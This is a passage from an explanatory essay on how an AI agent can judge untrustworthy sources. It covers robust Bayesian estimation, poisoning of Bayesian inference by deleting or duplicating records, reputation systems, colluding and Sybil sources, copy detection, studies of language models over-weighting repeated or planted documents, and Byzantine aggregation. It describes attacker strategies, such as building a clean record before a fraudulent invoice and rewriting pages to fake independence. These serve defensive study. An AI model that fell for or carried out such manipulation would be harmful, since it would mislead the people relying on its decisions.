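The loss-based update is Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues argue for the general form on the grounds that an agent should reach the same belief whether it updates on two observations together or one after the other. But a loss function has no natural scale, and doubling it makes every observation count twice as much. The user therefore has to calibrate the loss's weight against the prior, as *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses.

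Huber's loss is t²/2 for an error of t up to a limit k, and kt − k²/2 beyond it. Past the limit, the penalty rises in a straight line, so with k at £1.50, a quote of £1,000 moves the estimate no further than a quote of £12. The estimate for the ten quotes is £10.17, and it would stay there if the planted quote were £1 million.

*A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) shows the same contrast in a sample of 100 observations. It uses the posterior influence function, which measures how fast the posterior changes as a tiny share of the data moves to a chosen point. As that point moves away from the rest of the data, the influence grows without limit under the normal model but stays bounded under Huber's loss.

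Heavy-tailed likelihoods go further. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are rare but not astronomically so. Student's t distribution is the usual choice, with a density proportional to

(1 + (x − θ)²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2)

where a smaller ν means heavier tails. With ν at 3, a single miss of £990 is unlikely but believable, and the model accepts it in preference to nine misses of £99. The most probable price is then within a tenth of a penny of £10.

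An attacker who knows this will not plant £1,000. The table gives the most probable price under each method for that quote and for a more careful one:

| Method | Planted quote of £1,000 | Planted quote of £11.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood | £109.00 | £10.17 |
| Normal likelihood, power one half | £109.00 | £10.17 |
| Huber's loss, k = £1.50 | £10.17 | £10.17 |
| Student's t, ν = 3 | £10.00 | £10.10 |

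The outrageous quote barely moves the Student's t estimate, but the plausible one moves it by 10 pence. That is about the most that one planted quote can move this model's estimate, so the attacker gains little. The median, at £10.05, is also robust.

None of this helps if the attacker supplies most of the quotes. With ten planted quotes of £1,000 against nine honest ones, the t model estimates £1,000 and treats the honest quotes as outliers. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) notes that the theory guarantees protection only when there are enough non-outliers.

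The agent also has to know how widely honest quotes vary. If it must learn this from the same data, an extreme quote always has some effect on its estimate of the spread, however remote the quote is. *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression* (2022) calls the t model only "partially robust" for this reason. An attacker who can't move the agent's estimate of the quoted quantity may still be able to make the agent less sure of it.

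### How much contamination to allow for

Each of these methods has a setting (q, α, k or ν) that serves the same purpose as ε. Setting it for too little contamination leaves the agent exposed, while setting it for too much wastes honest evidence, which Miller and Dunson call the main disadvantage of their method. Past data are of limited help in choosing the setting because the attacker decides how much of the next batch to plant.

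One response is to estimate the contamination together with the model. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) does this and proves that the resulting posterior has bounded influence. The proof concerns a very small amount of contamination at a single point. This is reassuring about one absurd quote, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker writes a third of the data and makes it look ordinary.

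### Attacks on Bayesian estimates

Recent work on poisoning shows that an attacker may need to change very little. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, considered an attacker who can delete or duplicate real records but can't invent new ones. The attacker knows the data and the model, and the victim doesn't suspect interference.

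One test used data from a trial of small business loans in Mexico that covered 16,560 businesses. On the original data, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71, with a 95% interval that just included zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, or 0.12% of the data, the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, which would have led a policymaker to the opposite conclusion. The victim's model had heavy-tailed priors but a normal likelihood, so nothing limited how far an extreme profit or loss could move the estimate.

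*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) describes attacks that aim to change the decision itself. A Bayesian decision depends only on the expected value of each option, so an attacker needs to shift just those values. In the paper's main example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work costing $2,000. With the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about $2,188, so the regulator orders the work. Deleting seven homes, all in other counties, lowers that cost to about $1,976 and reverses the decision.

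Deletions in other counties affected the result for Lake County because the model uses each county's data to help estimate the others, which normally makes its estimates more accurate. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close, so seven deletions is not a typical number. In a second example, a survey of soil pollution along the river Meuse, it took deleting 20 of 152 sites to nearly erase the evidence that flooding raises zinc levels. The estimated effect fell from 0.42 to 0.05.

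Deletion is hard to defend against by judging records one at a time, because every remaining record is genuine. A seller who shows only favourable reviews poses the same problem. A likelihood that bounds each record's influence should make each deletion less effective, but it can't restore the missing records. Naveiro and colleagues point out that existing Bayesian defences that model the attacker deal with inputs altered at prediction time, and have not yet been extended to poisoned data.

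An agent can also use the attack to audit an estimate before acting on it, by searching its own data for a small set of records whose removal would change the decision. In the radon example, the agent would have found that the order to do the work depended on as few as seven of the 919 homes, which is a good reason to measure the new home first.

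## Learning how far to trust a source from its record

The calculations so far used either a given accuracy for an honest source or a guessed range. An agent can also learn that accuracy from the source's past reports, most simply by counting how many turned out right. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) based a reputation score for online commerce on counts of this kind.

### Counting right and wrong reports

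Let θ be the probability that a source's next report is right. An agent that knows nothing about the source can start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r right reports and s wrong ones, its beliefs about θ follow a Beta distribution, with a density proportional to θ^r (1 − θ)^s. The average of that distribution is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A source with 20 right reports and none wrong therefore scores 21/22, or about 0.95, and one with two right reports and none wrong scores 0.75. The distribution also shows how certain each score is. After 20 right reports the agent can be 95% sure that θ is above 0.87, but after two it can be 95% sure only that θ is above 0.37.

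If the source is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no, an estimated accuracy of 21/22 gives its next yes a likelihood ratio of 21. After n correct reports in a row, the ratio is n + 1. The agent with the invoice needed a ratio of 931 to be 95% sure of a change of bank details, so it would need 930 correct reports in a row from the same source.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. A supplier may know its own delivery dates well but know little about its competitors' prices. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) gave language-model agents a record that uses verified answers to estimate each adviser's reliability on each type of question. This record identified capable advisers sooner than counts of past successes did.

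A source's accuracy can also change over time. A common remedy is to give old reports less weight, for example by multiplying every past count by 0.9 whenever a new report arrives. The agent then notices a decline sooner, but a source's record never counts for more than ten reports, so no source can score above 11/12.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Counting how often a source was right requires someone to establish which of its reports were right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, 1979) describes a method that doesn't require this, intended for medical records in which several clinicians assess the same patient and disagree.

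In a simple version of their method, the agent provisionally accepts the majority answer to each question and scores each source by how often it agrees with those answers. It then calculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to sources with better scores, and uses these probabilities to rescore the sources. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle. Truth discovery, a field of computer science that reconciles conflicting data from many websites, uses similar loops.

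The loop works when sources make their mistakes independently, because accurate sources then agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. But colluding sources also agree. Suppose three sources answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. An honest source gets all ten right. The other two belong to one fraudster and give identical answers, six right and four wrong.

The majority answer matches the fraudster's every time, so the fraudster's sources each start with ten out of ten and the honest source with six. Under the Beta rule, these records become scores of 11/12 and 7/12, or odds of 11 and 1.4 that a given answer is right. The evidence on each disputed question then favours the false answer by 11 × 11 / 1.4, or about 86 to 1. The loop settles at an accuracy of 91% for the fraudster's sources and 58% for the honest source, with a probability of about 99% for each false answer.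 Starting the loop with ten out of ten for the honest source and six for the others leads to the same result after a few more rounds.

Verifying even a few answers makes a large difference. If the agent verifies one of the four disputed answers, the probability it assigns to the remaining false answers drops to about 85%. If it verifies two, it comes to trust the honest source most, and the probability it assigns to the other two false answers drops to about 31%. An agent that can check only a few answers should therefore check those on which its sources disagree.

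### Discounting what a source passes on

*Subjective logic* is a system for reasoning with opinions that include an explicit amount of uncertainty. Jøsang gave an early statement of it in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which sum to 1, and a base rate a, which is the probability of the claim without any evidence. *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the overall probability as b + au.

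A record of r right and s wrong reports gives a belief of b = r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief of d = s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty of u = 2/(r + s + 2). Twenty right reports and none wrong give a belief of 0.909, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.091. With a base rate of one half, the overall probability is 21/22, the same as the Beta score.

The agent discounts a source's opinion of a claim by multiplying the source's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source, then assigning the rest to uncertainty. Suppose a trade directory with that record states with certainty that the supplier has changed banks, which is a belief of 1. The agent's belief in the change is then 0.909 × 1 = 0.909, and its uncertainty is 0.091. With a 2% base rate, the overall probability is 0.909 + 0.02 × 0.091, or about 91%.

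Bayes' rule gives a very different answer from the same record. A likelihood ratio of 21 raises the odds from 1:49 to 21:49, which is a probability of 30%. Trust discounting differs because it uses the directory's record as the chance that its conclusion is right, whatever the conclusion is. That would be reasonable if the directory had built its record on claims as unlikely as this one. If it built the record on routine questions, discounting makes a surprising claim seem far too probable. Discounting does handle distrusted sources sensibly, because it turns distrust into uncertainty instead of disbelief in the message, so a source that the agent doesn't trust at all leaves the claim at its base rate.

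### Trust as an investment

A source's record predicts its future reports only if the source keeps behaving as it did. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that in repeated games with incomplete information, a player may profit by building a reputation for being a type it is not. For example, a fraudster could correctly answer 20 questions about opening hours and delivery times, then supply false bank details for a £50,000 invoice. Even after the agent discovers the fraud, the fraudster's Beta score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91 (21/23).

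The clean record was also poor evidence of honesty. Suppose honest senders answer correctly 95% of the time, one sender in ten is hostile, and a patient fraudster always answers low-stakes questions correctly. An honest sender answers all 20 questions correctly only 36% of the time, while the fraudster always does. The perfect record raises the probability that the sender is hostile from 10% to 24%. It does rule out incompetent sources, but the agent can't rule out a patient fraudster by asking questions that the fraudster is willing to answer truthfully.

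Feng and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack. They replaced a set share of the advisers' answers with wrong ones, so no adviser saved its lies for the question where they would do the most damage.

Weighting each report by the amount at stake makes the attack harder. Twenty correct answers on £10 questions would then count as £200 of experience, which is very little compared with a £50,000 payment. The fraudster could still build a record on high-stakes questions, but would first have to give the agent a lot of valuable true information.

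A source with a bad record can also come back under a new name. After three right reports and ten wrong ones, its Beta score is 4/15, or 0.27, while a newcomer with no record scores 0.5, so the source gains by changing its name. The agent can prevent this by starting newcomers lower. If it replaces the uniform prior with one equivalent to one right report and nine wrong ones, newcomers start at 0.1, and only a source that scores below 0.1 gains from a new name. Honest newcomers then take longer to earn trust, since each needs eight correct reports in a row to reach 0.5.

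An attacker with two accounts might use one to put errors into a shared document and the other to correct them, so that the second account builds a record of accurate corrections.

### Multiplicative weights

Some learning methods guarantee a limit on the agent's losses without assuming that sources behave consistently. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) surveys one such method, *multiplicative weights*, whose guarantee holds even if sources coordinate and choose their answers after seeing how much weight the agent gives them.

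In the simplest version, each of n sources starts with a weight of 1. The agent adopts whichever yes-or-no answer has more total weight behind it. Once it learns the right answer, it multiplies the weight of every source that was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a learning rate of at most one half. If the best source makes m mistakes, the number of mistakes the agent makes, M, satisfies

M ≤ 2(1 + η)m + (2 ln n)/η

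The proof compares the total weight of all the sources with the weight of the best one. Whenever the agent is wrong, sources holding at least half of the total weight gave the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most 1 − η/2 of its previous value. After the agent has made M mistakes, the total is at most n(1 − η/2)^M. The total is also at least (1 − η)^m, because it includes the weight of the best source, which has made m mistakes. The agent therefore can't keep making mistakes for long unless the best source does too.

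Suppose ten sources answer 1,000 questions, the best source is wrong 20 times, and η is one third. The agent makes at most 67 mistakes, even if the other nine sources work together against it. If it instead picks one source at random for each question, with probability proportional to weight, its expected number of mistakes is at most about 34.

The agent's *regret* is its total loss minus the best source's. With a suitable η, the expected regret of the random version over T questions is at most 2√(T ln n), so the average regret per question approaches zero as T grows.

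The method needs at least one good source, and the agent has to find out how every source did on each question, including sources it didn't follow. The agent can also make expensive mistakes early on. With η at one half, nine sources that always lie together will outvote one perfect source four times before its weight exceeds their combined weight. The general version accepts any losses between −1 and 1, so the agent can scale them by the amount at stake and stop low-stakes questions from shifting the weights much. But if the first four disputes are all about whether to pay £50,000 invoices, the agent wrongly pays all four. The guarantee is therefore more useful for many small decisions than for a few large ones.

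### Limiting influence to what a source has earned

The *influence limiter* directly limits the damage that adversarial sources can do. Resnick and Sami introduced it in 2007 and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). They designed it for recommender systems, where a seller might create many fake accounts to promote a product.

The system handles ratings in the order they arrive and records how far each one moves its prediction of what a particular user will think of an item. If that user later rates the item, the system can check whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. A rater earns credit for improvements and loses it for damage. Before accepting a new rating, the system limits its influence so that it can do no more harm than the rater's net credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n. One identity can therefore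 do at most c/n of net damage, and n identities can do at most c in total.

An agent could apply the same rule to its sources, using verified outcomes in place of the user's rating. If a source built up trust and then betrayed it, the damage could exceed the good it had done by at most c/n. A source that only repeats what the agent already believes would gain no trust, because its reports don't change the agent's prediction. The method measures damage as prediction error, so the agent would have to weight errors by their stakes. Otherwise, a source could gain enough trust from correct answers about opening hours to mislead the agent about a bank account.

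The drawback is that the agent ignores some of what honest newcomers tell it. A source with little influence can earn only a little credit at a time, so its allowance grows roughly exponentially. If c is 1 and the agent wants protection against 1,000 identities, each source starts with an allowance of 0.001. If each helpful report raises the allowance by a tenth, a source needs 73 helpful reports to reach 1. With protection against a million identities, it would need 145.

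Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also proved that any method with the same protection must lose information at that rate in the worst case, because an informed rater can look like a random guesser until it has rated many items. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an attacker with unlimited identities. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating on a prediction, not ratings designed to mislead the system about later items.

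### Pooling experience between agents

An agent that has never dealt with a seller or website may be able to learn from other agents that have. But if agents share their results, an attacker can join in and report false ones. In *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, Christiano (2016) identifies this as a general weakness of algorithms that pool data from many users.

*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a reputation system that works even when most users are malicious. In each round, one user chooses whether to deal with a resource, such as a seller. Accepting brings a payoff between −1 and 1, and rejecting brings 0. The system aims to do nearly as well for the honest users as if they had known each other from the start, pooled their results and dealt only with the best set of resources.

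An earlier version of the paper, Christiano (2014), explains the mechanism. The system keeps a table with an acceptance probability for every pair of participants, all set to 1 at the start. After each reported payoff, a learning algorithm proposes "joins", which make some pairs more likely to deal with each other, and "cuts", which make others less likely to. It chooses these changes for their expected effect on payoffs, and the system adjusts the table. If the honest users were doing much worse than they could, joining them to each other and to good resources while cutting them off from everyone else would be a large improvement. The learning algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed set of changes, so such an improvement can't remain available for long, even though the system never has to identify the honest users.

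For N participants and T rounds, the honest users' total regret is at most on the order of (NT²)^(1/3). With k rounds per participant, each malicious participant adds regret on the order of k^(2/3). The average regret per round shrinks as k^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds per participant. Christiano also proved that no method can always keep total regret below the order of √(NT).

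These results assume that participants have verifiable identities, that honest users report their payoffs truthfully and that interactions happen one at a time. They limit the damage from each malicious identity, but not tightly enough to discourage an attacker who can create identities easily. Users may also need a lot of experience. In an example where users exchange favours, Christiano estimated that each user would need tens of thousands of interactions, and thought that better bounds might reduce this to hundreds.

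In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano (2017) obtains tighter limits on the harm dishonest users can do when the system knows who is connected to whom. The harm then depends on the share of honest users' connections that lead to dishonest users, which may be far smaller than the dishonest share of all users. Charging an entry fee might make it unprofitable to create many fake identities, but he left that as an open problem.

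He also found that when users must choose among many options and see only the result of the one they picked, no method of pooling that resists manipulation can do much better in the worst case than each user learning alone. Agents therefore gain more from sharing verdicts on a particular seller than from searching together for the best of a thousand.

### Trusting whoever agrees

An agent that has no outcomes to check may count a report as right when it matches what the agent already believes. Suppose it starts out trusting source A slightly more than source B. Over 100 questions the two disagree 40 times, and B is right each time they disagree. The agent sides with A in every dispute, so it marks B wrong and raises A's score for each of A's 40 mistakes. By the end, A scores 101/102, or 99%, and B scores 61/102, or 60%. If the agent then stops reading B, B's later reports can't change its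 beliefs.

The agent can avoid this by scoring sources only on answers it has checked. If it checks four of the 40 disputes, chosen at random, and counts only those, A scores 1/6 and B scores 5/6. Some outcomes take months to appear, so the agent should keep each source's original reports and update the source's score once the outcomes are known. Claims that nobody ever checks give the agent no good reason to raise a source's score.

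Another remedy is to keep giving every source a chance to show that it is reliable. The 2017 version of Christiano's system accepts any proposed interaction with at least a small probability, however bad the source's record. This rule would be expensive for payments, because an agent that accepted 1% of requests from distrusted senders would pay about ten of every 1,000 fraudulent invoices. For reports, the agent can record what a distrusted source says without acting on it and compare it with the outcome later. If the agent can judge a seller's goods only by buying them, a small trial purchase is the cheapest way to find out whether its distrust is still justified.

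## Telling independent evidence from copies

A source's track record helps an agent decide how much to trust it, but doesn't show whether several sources got their information independently. The six web pages that show the supplier's new account number could be independent confirmations, copies of one mistaken notice, or the work of one fraudster. If they share an origin, the agent should give all six together roughly the weight it would give one.

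### When one attacker may control every report

Suppose n pages all say yes, the supplier has changed its bank details. Honest pages are right with probability h = 0.95, as before, and err independently. This time q = 0.1 is the probability that a single fraudster controls all n pages and makes every one of them say yes. The likelihood ratio of n yeses is then

[(1 − q)hⁿ + q] / [(1 − q)(1 − h)ⁿ + q]

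The last column of the table shows what the agent would believe if it multiplied the ratio for one page by itself n times.

| Pages saying yes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real change | Probability if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 8.9 | 15% | 47% |
| 3 | 8.7 | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 1.7 | 3% | over 99.9% |

For three pages, multiplying gives a ratio of about 290 instead of 8.7. The larger figure would be correct if each page had its own separate 10% chance of being hostile, because three unconnected fraudsters are much less likely than one. But if one fraudster may be responsible for all the pages, further pages rule out honest mistakes without making fraud any less likely.

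In the invoice example, one other page shows the old account number. A fraudster gains nothing from that page, so the agent can give it the full likelihood ratio for an honest no, 1/19. If one fraudster may have written the other six, their combined ratio is 7.6, and the probability of a real change falls from 2% to 0.8%. If the agent treated the six as independent, it would put that probability at 99%.

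### Agreement as a warning

In the table, the likelihood ratio falls after the second page. Honest pages sometimes contain errors, so even if the change were real, ten of them would all report it only 60% of the time, while a fraudster's ten pages always would. Perfect agreement among many pages is therefore better evidence of fraud than of a real change.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect for accidental failures. One of their examples is an identity parade, where witnesses try to pick out the person who committed a crime. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a badly run parade, such as one where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1 parade in 100 is badly run and the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty,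 the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only 1 parade in 10,000 is badly run, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. The rule has a sound statistical basis, though the exact figures depend on assumptions about how often proceedings go wrong and whether the judges decide independently.

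A fraudster can deliberately plant disagreement, which wouldn't happen in a badly run identity parade. If fraudsters always made all ten pages support the claim, one dissenting page among the ten would rule out a fraudster in control of them all, and the likelihood ratio would be about 17 billion. If fraudsters instead planted one dissenting page half the time, the ratio would be 6.7. An agent should therefore be suspicious of unanimity without taking a little disagreement as proof of independence.

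### Counting observations instead of reports

How strongly ten pages support a claim depends on how many observations they are based on. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls each distinct underlying observation an *evidence root*. A report can introduce a new root, such as a fresh instrument reading, or relay one from an earlier report. Two transcripts are *provenance-equivalent* if they contain the same set of relevant roots, however often their reports repeat them. An agent should reach the same belief from either transcript if it starts with the same odds and has the same records for its sources.

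They also derive the exact Bayesian answer. Suppose a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and its new observations include y distinct roots that say yes and m that say no. With a uniform prior on the source's accuracy, as in the Beta score, the agent multiplies its odds by

(c + y)! (w + m)! / [(c + m)! (w + y)!]

where c! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to c. It does this once for each source, and relays don't enter the formula.

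One of their prompts is about whether a valve is open, with a starting probability of 65%. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, measures it and reports that it is open. Her report is three times as likely if the valve is open as if it is closed, so it raises the probability to 85%. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats it, which leaves the probability at 85%. If Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once, then took his own reading and also found the valve open, the probability would rise to 94%. If Ava took a second reading instead and got the same result, it would rise only to 93%, because both readings depend on her accuracy, which is uncertain.

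The agent's own notes can also repeat other sources. If the three-month-old note about the supplier's plans came from the fraudster's website, it adds no evidence beyond the website itself. Many such pages could fill the agent's memory with notes that all trace back to one source.

### How language models treat repetition

Language models often count repetition as extra support. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally trusted a government source over a social media user. But when the user's table of facts appeared twice, all 13 preferred the repeated version. Naming a second user who agreed, without repeating the table, did not reverse the preference for the government source. Instructions to disregard repetition helped but were usually not enough. Fine-tuning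 one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%.

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that all contradicted their initial answer. Paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70–77% of cases, compared with 63–68% for the same number of distinct documents. The effect was weaker when the model had already seen one document on each side, but even then only the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, consistently gave distinct documents more weight.

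A more capable model can recognise that sources share an origin and still fail to use that knowledge. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, some of which reported different analyses of the same clinical trial. When asked which of two new papers came from an independent trial, the model answered correctly 10 times out of 10 in each of three cases. When asked in separate calls to weigh the evidence, it marked the same-trial paper as independent corroboration all 15 times. It did not make this mistake with exact duplicates.

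Krishna and colleagues then added study identifiers and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In two further cases, this cut GPT-5.5's errors from four calls in five to none, and the model still credited the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, still made the mistake every time. The test was small, but it suggests that an agent should sort its sources by origin in a separate step before weighing them.

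The problem arises even without an attacker. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports on 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. In 85 of them (33%), the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to the same original evidence. A check that treated different websites as independent sources would have missed nearly all of these cases.

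### Training a model to discount relays

Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to follow the evidence-root rule. They generated thousands of yes-or-no questions, each with 14 matched transcripts. One contains a single observation, and others add relays, a new observation or both. Several add two new observations, separately, together or in reverse order. In one pair, the same author reports the same result, and the transcripts differ only in whether the text describes it as a relay or as a new measurement.

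Their method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training, uses the exact Bayesian probability as the target for seven of the transcripts. It also penalises a model for

- changing its answer when a transcript gains only relays or irrelevant observations
- changing its answer by the wrong amount when a new observation arrives after relays or other evidence
- changing its answer when the same observations appear in a different order.

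The comparison models learned from the seven targets alone. The researchers measured each model's belief as the log-odds it gave to "YES" over "NO" as the next word. The table shows averages over three training runs, on questions that differed from the training questions in, for example, subject, wording or length of the relay chain. The researchers measured drift on a separate set of long relay chains.

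| Measure | Qwen3-4B, comparison → new method | Phi-4-mini, comparison → new method |
|---|---|---|
| Error in updating on new evidence | 0.68 → 0.40 (41% lower) | 0.75 → 0.41 (44% lower) |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 → 0.09 (91% lower) | 1.11 → 0.12 (89% lower) |
| Extra response to a new measurement over a copy (ideal: 1) | 0.03 → 0.78 | 0.07 → 0.77 |

A drift of 1 in log-odds moves a belief from 50% to 73%, here without any new evidence. The last row shows that the trained models had not simply learned to ignore later reports. The comparison models treated a copy and a new measurement almost identically.

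The researchers also simulated a feedback loop in which a more confident model caused more people to repeat its answer back to it. After three rounds, the new method had reduced drift by about 70% for Qwen3-4B and 91% for Phi-4-mini.

The gains were much smaller when the starting probabilities and the sources' records contained unfamiliar numbers. Update error then fell by only 11–14%, and the probabilities themselves became slightly less accurate. The new method also trained on 13 transcripts per question instead of seven, so the extra examples may account for some of the improvement.

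The main limitation for an agent facing attackers is that every prompt gave the true source of each report. Ava reported taking a new reading without seeing any other report, but a fraudster could write the same sentence. Huang and colleagues didn't test missing or false lineage. They note that mistaking a relay for a new observation counts evidence twice, while the opposite mistake discards evidence. They also wrote a simple program that read the prompts and recovered the Bayesian answer in all 16,800 cases they checked. An agent with clearly labelled, reliable lineage could therefore use ordinary software for this calculation, so establishing the lineage is the harder problem.

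### Inferring copying when lineage is missing

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that accurate sources agree even when neither copies the other, but independent sources rarely make the same mistake. *Data Fusion* (2015) turns this into a Bayesian test for whether two sources took some of their data from a common origin.

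*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which a copier takes 80% of its values from another source and there are 50 possible wrong values. Suppose both sources are right 95% of the time. If they share a value known to be correct, the odds that one copied from the other rise by a factor of only 1.04. If they share a value known to be wrong, the odds rise by a factor of about 800.

There are millions of possible wrong account numbers, so six independent clerical errors would almost never produce the same one. The six pages therefore agree because the number is real or because they share an origin, but their agreement doesn't show which. If all six also gave the same wrong postcode for the supplier, a shared origin would be much more likely.

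To use this test, the agent must know which values are wrong, but to work that out it may need to know who copied from whom. The usual remedy is to estimate copying in the same loop as the answers and source accuracy. Unless the agent verifies a few answers, this loop can settle on false ones, as the simpler version can.

Timing is another clue. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that infer copying from each source's update history, and others that use follower links and reposts on social media. Six pages that all appeared in the week before the invoice are suspicious, as are pages that share a registered owner, hosting account or contact address.

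### What forging independence costs

Similar wording is the easiest sign of copying to remove, because a language model can rewrite one page in many ways. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) tested a method for removing duplicate reports and found that it responded strongly to how the reports were written but barely to whether they shared evidence. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar problem with documents they planted in search results to build their benchmark. A simple rule based on date format, page length and clean text found 90.5% of the planted documents with no false alarms. After they matched the documents' format to the surrounding results, the rule found none.

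An attacker can also vary small errors between pages, stagger the publication dates and register each site separately. If a convincing site costs £50 (an invented figure), twenty cost £1,000. Spending that on each attempt to get a fake £50,000 invoice paid is profitable on average if more than one attempt in 50 succeeds. Older sites cost more or take months to prepare, though a hacked site already has a history and a separate owner.

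Signs that pages share an origin are usually more informative than the absence of such signs, because most attackers want their pages to look independent. But an attacker who wants to discredit a true claim may republish honest pages so that they look like copies of one another. An agent loses some of the evidence from these pages if it counts them as one source, and all of it if it ignores suspected copies.

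The agent can learn more from an observation that the attacker would have to compromise separately, such as the supplier's answer when called on the phone number already on file. Rules that combine sources and tolerate a limited number of hostile ones also depend on telling independent sources from copies, because a rule that tolerates three hostile pages doesn't protect against one person who can publish twenty.

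## Combining sources when an attacker controls some of them

After an agent has grouped copies by origin, some of the remaining sources may still be hostile, and the agent won't know which. Computer scientists call a source *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including in coordination with others, and nothing identifies it as hostile. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who have surrounded a city and must all attack or all retreat. They communicate only by messenger, and some of the generals are traitors.

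### Why generals need more than a majority

In the basic version, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave. A commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee this if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A to attack, and lieutenant B tells A that the commander said to retreat. Either B is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and A can't tell which. A must attack if the commander is loyal, so A has to attack in both cases. By the same argument, B must retreat whenever the commander tells B to. A traitorous commander can therefore make A attack and B retreat, even though both are loyal.

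Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. With four generals and one traitor, each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true versions. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. The minimum is the same even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other. It no longer applies if the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, because two conflicting orders signed by the commander show that the commander is a traitor.

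An agent that reads independent sources for its own use has an easier task than the generals. The generals must all act alike even though a traitor can tell each of them something different, so they need extra loyal members. A single agent has one set of reports and doesn't need to reach agreement with anyone. If more than half of its sources are honest and accurate, the majority answer is right. The agent can therefore tolerate three hostile sources out of seven, while seven generals can tolerate only two traitors.

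The stricter limit applies again when several agents must act consistently. A website could show the old account number to the agent that approves an invoice and a new one to the agent that pays it. One agent could prevent this by fetching the page and sending the other a signed copy. Both would then use the same number, but it could still be wrong. As Lamport and colleagues point out, solving the generals' problem only ensures that every processor uses the same input, so an important input should come from several separate devices.

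### Combining numbers

Suppose seven sellers each quote a price and a delivery time for a part. The five honest quotes are £10 and 5 days, £9 and 5 days, £11 and 5 days, £10 and 4 days, and £10 and 6 days. The other two sellers are working together, and both quote £45 and 5 days. The average price is £20.

No choice of weights can make averaging safe. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if every source has some weight, one hostile source that knows the other reports can set the weighted average to any value it likes. They were studying machine learning spread over many computers, each of which proposes a change to the model. Several other methods limit what a hostile report can do:

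- The *median* takes the middle value of each quantity separately.
- The *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values, here two of each, and averages the rest.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report pulls on it equally hard, however far away it is.
- *Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one of the reports. For each report it adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others, where n is the number of reports and f is the number that may be hostile. It picks the report with the lowest total.

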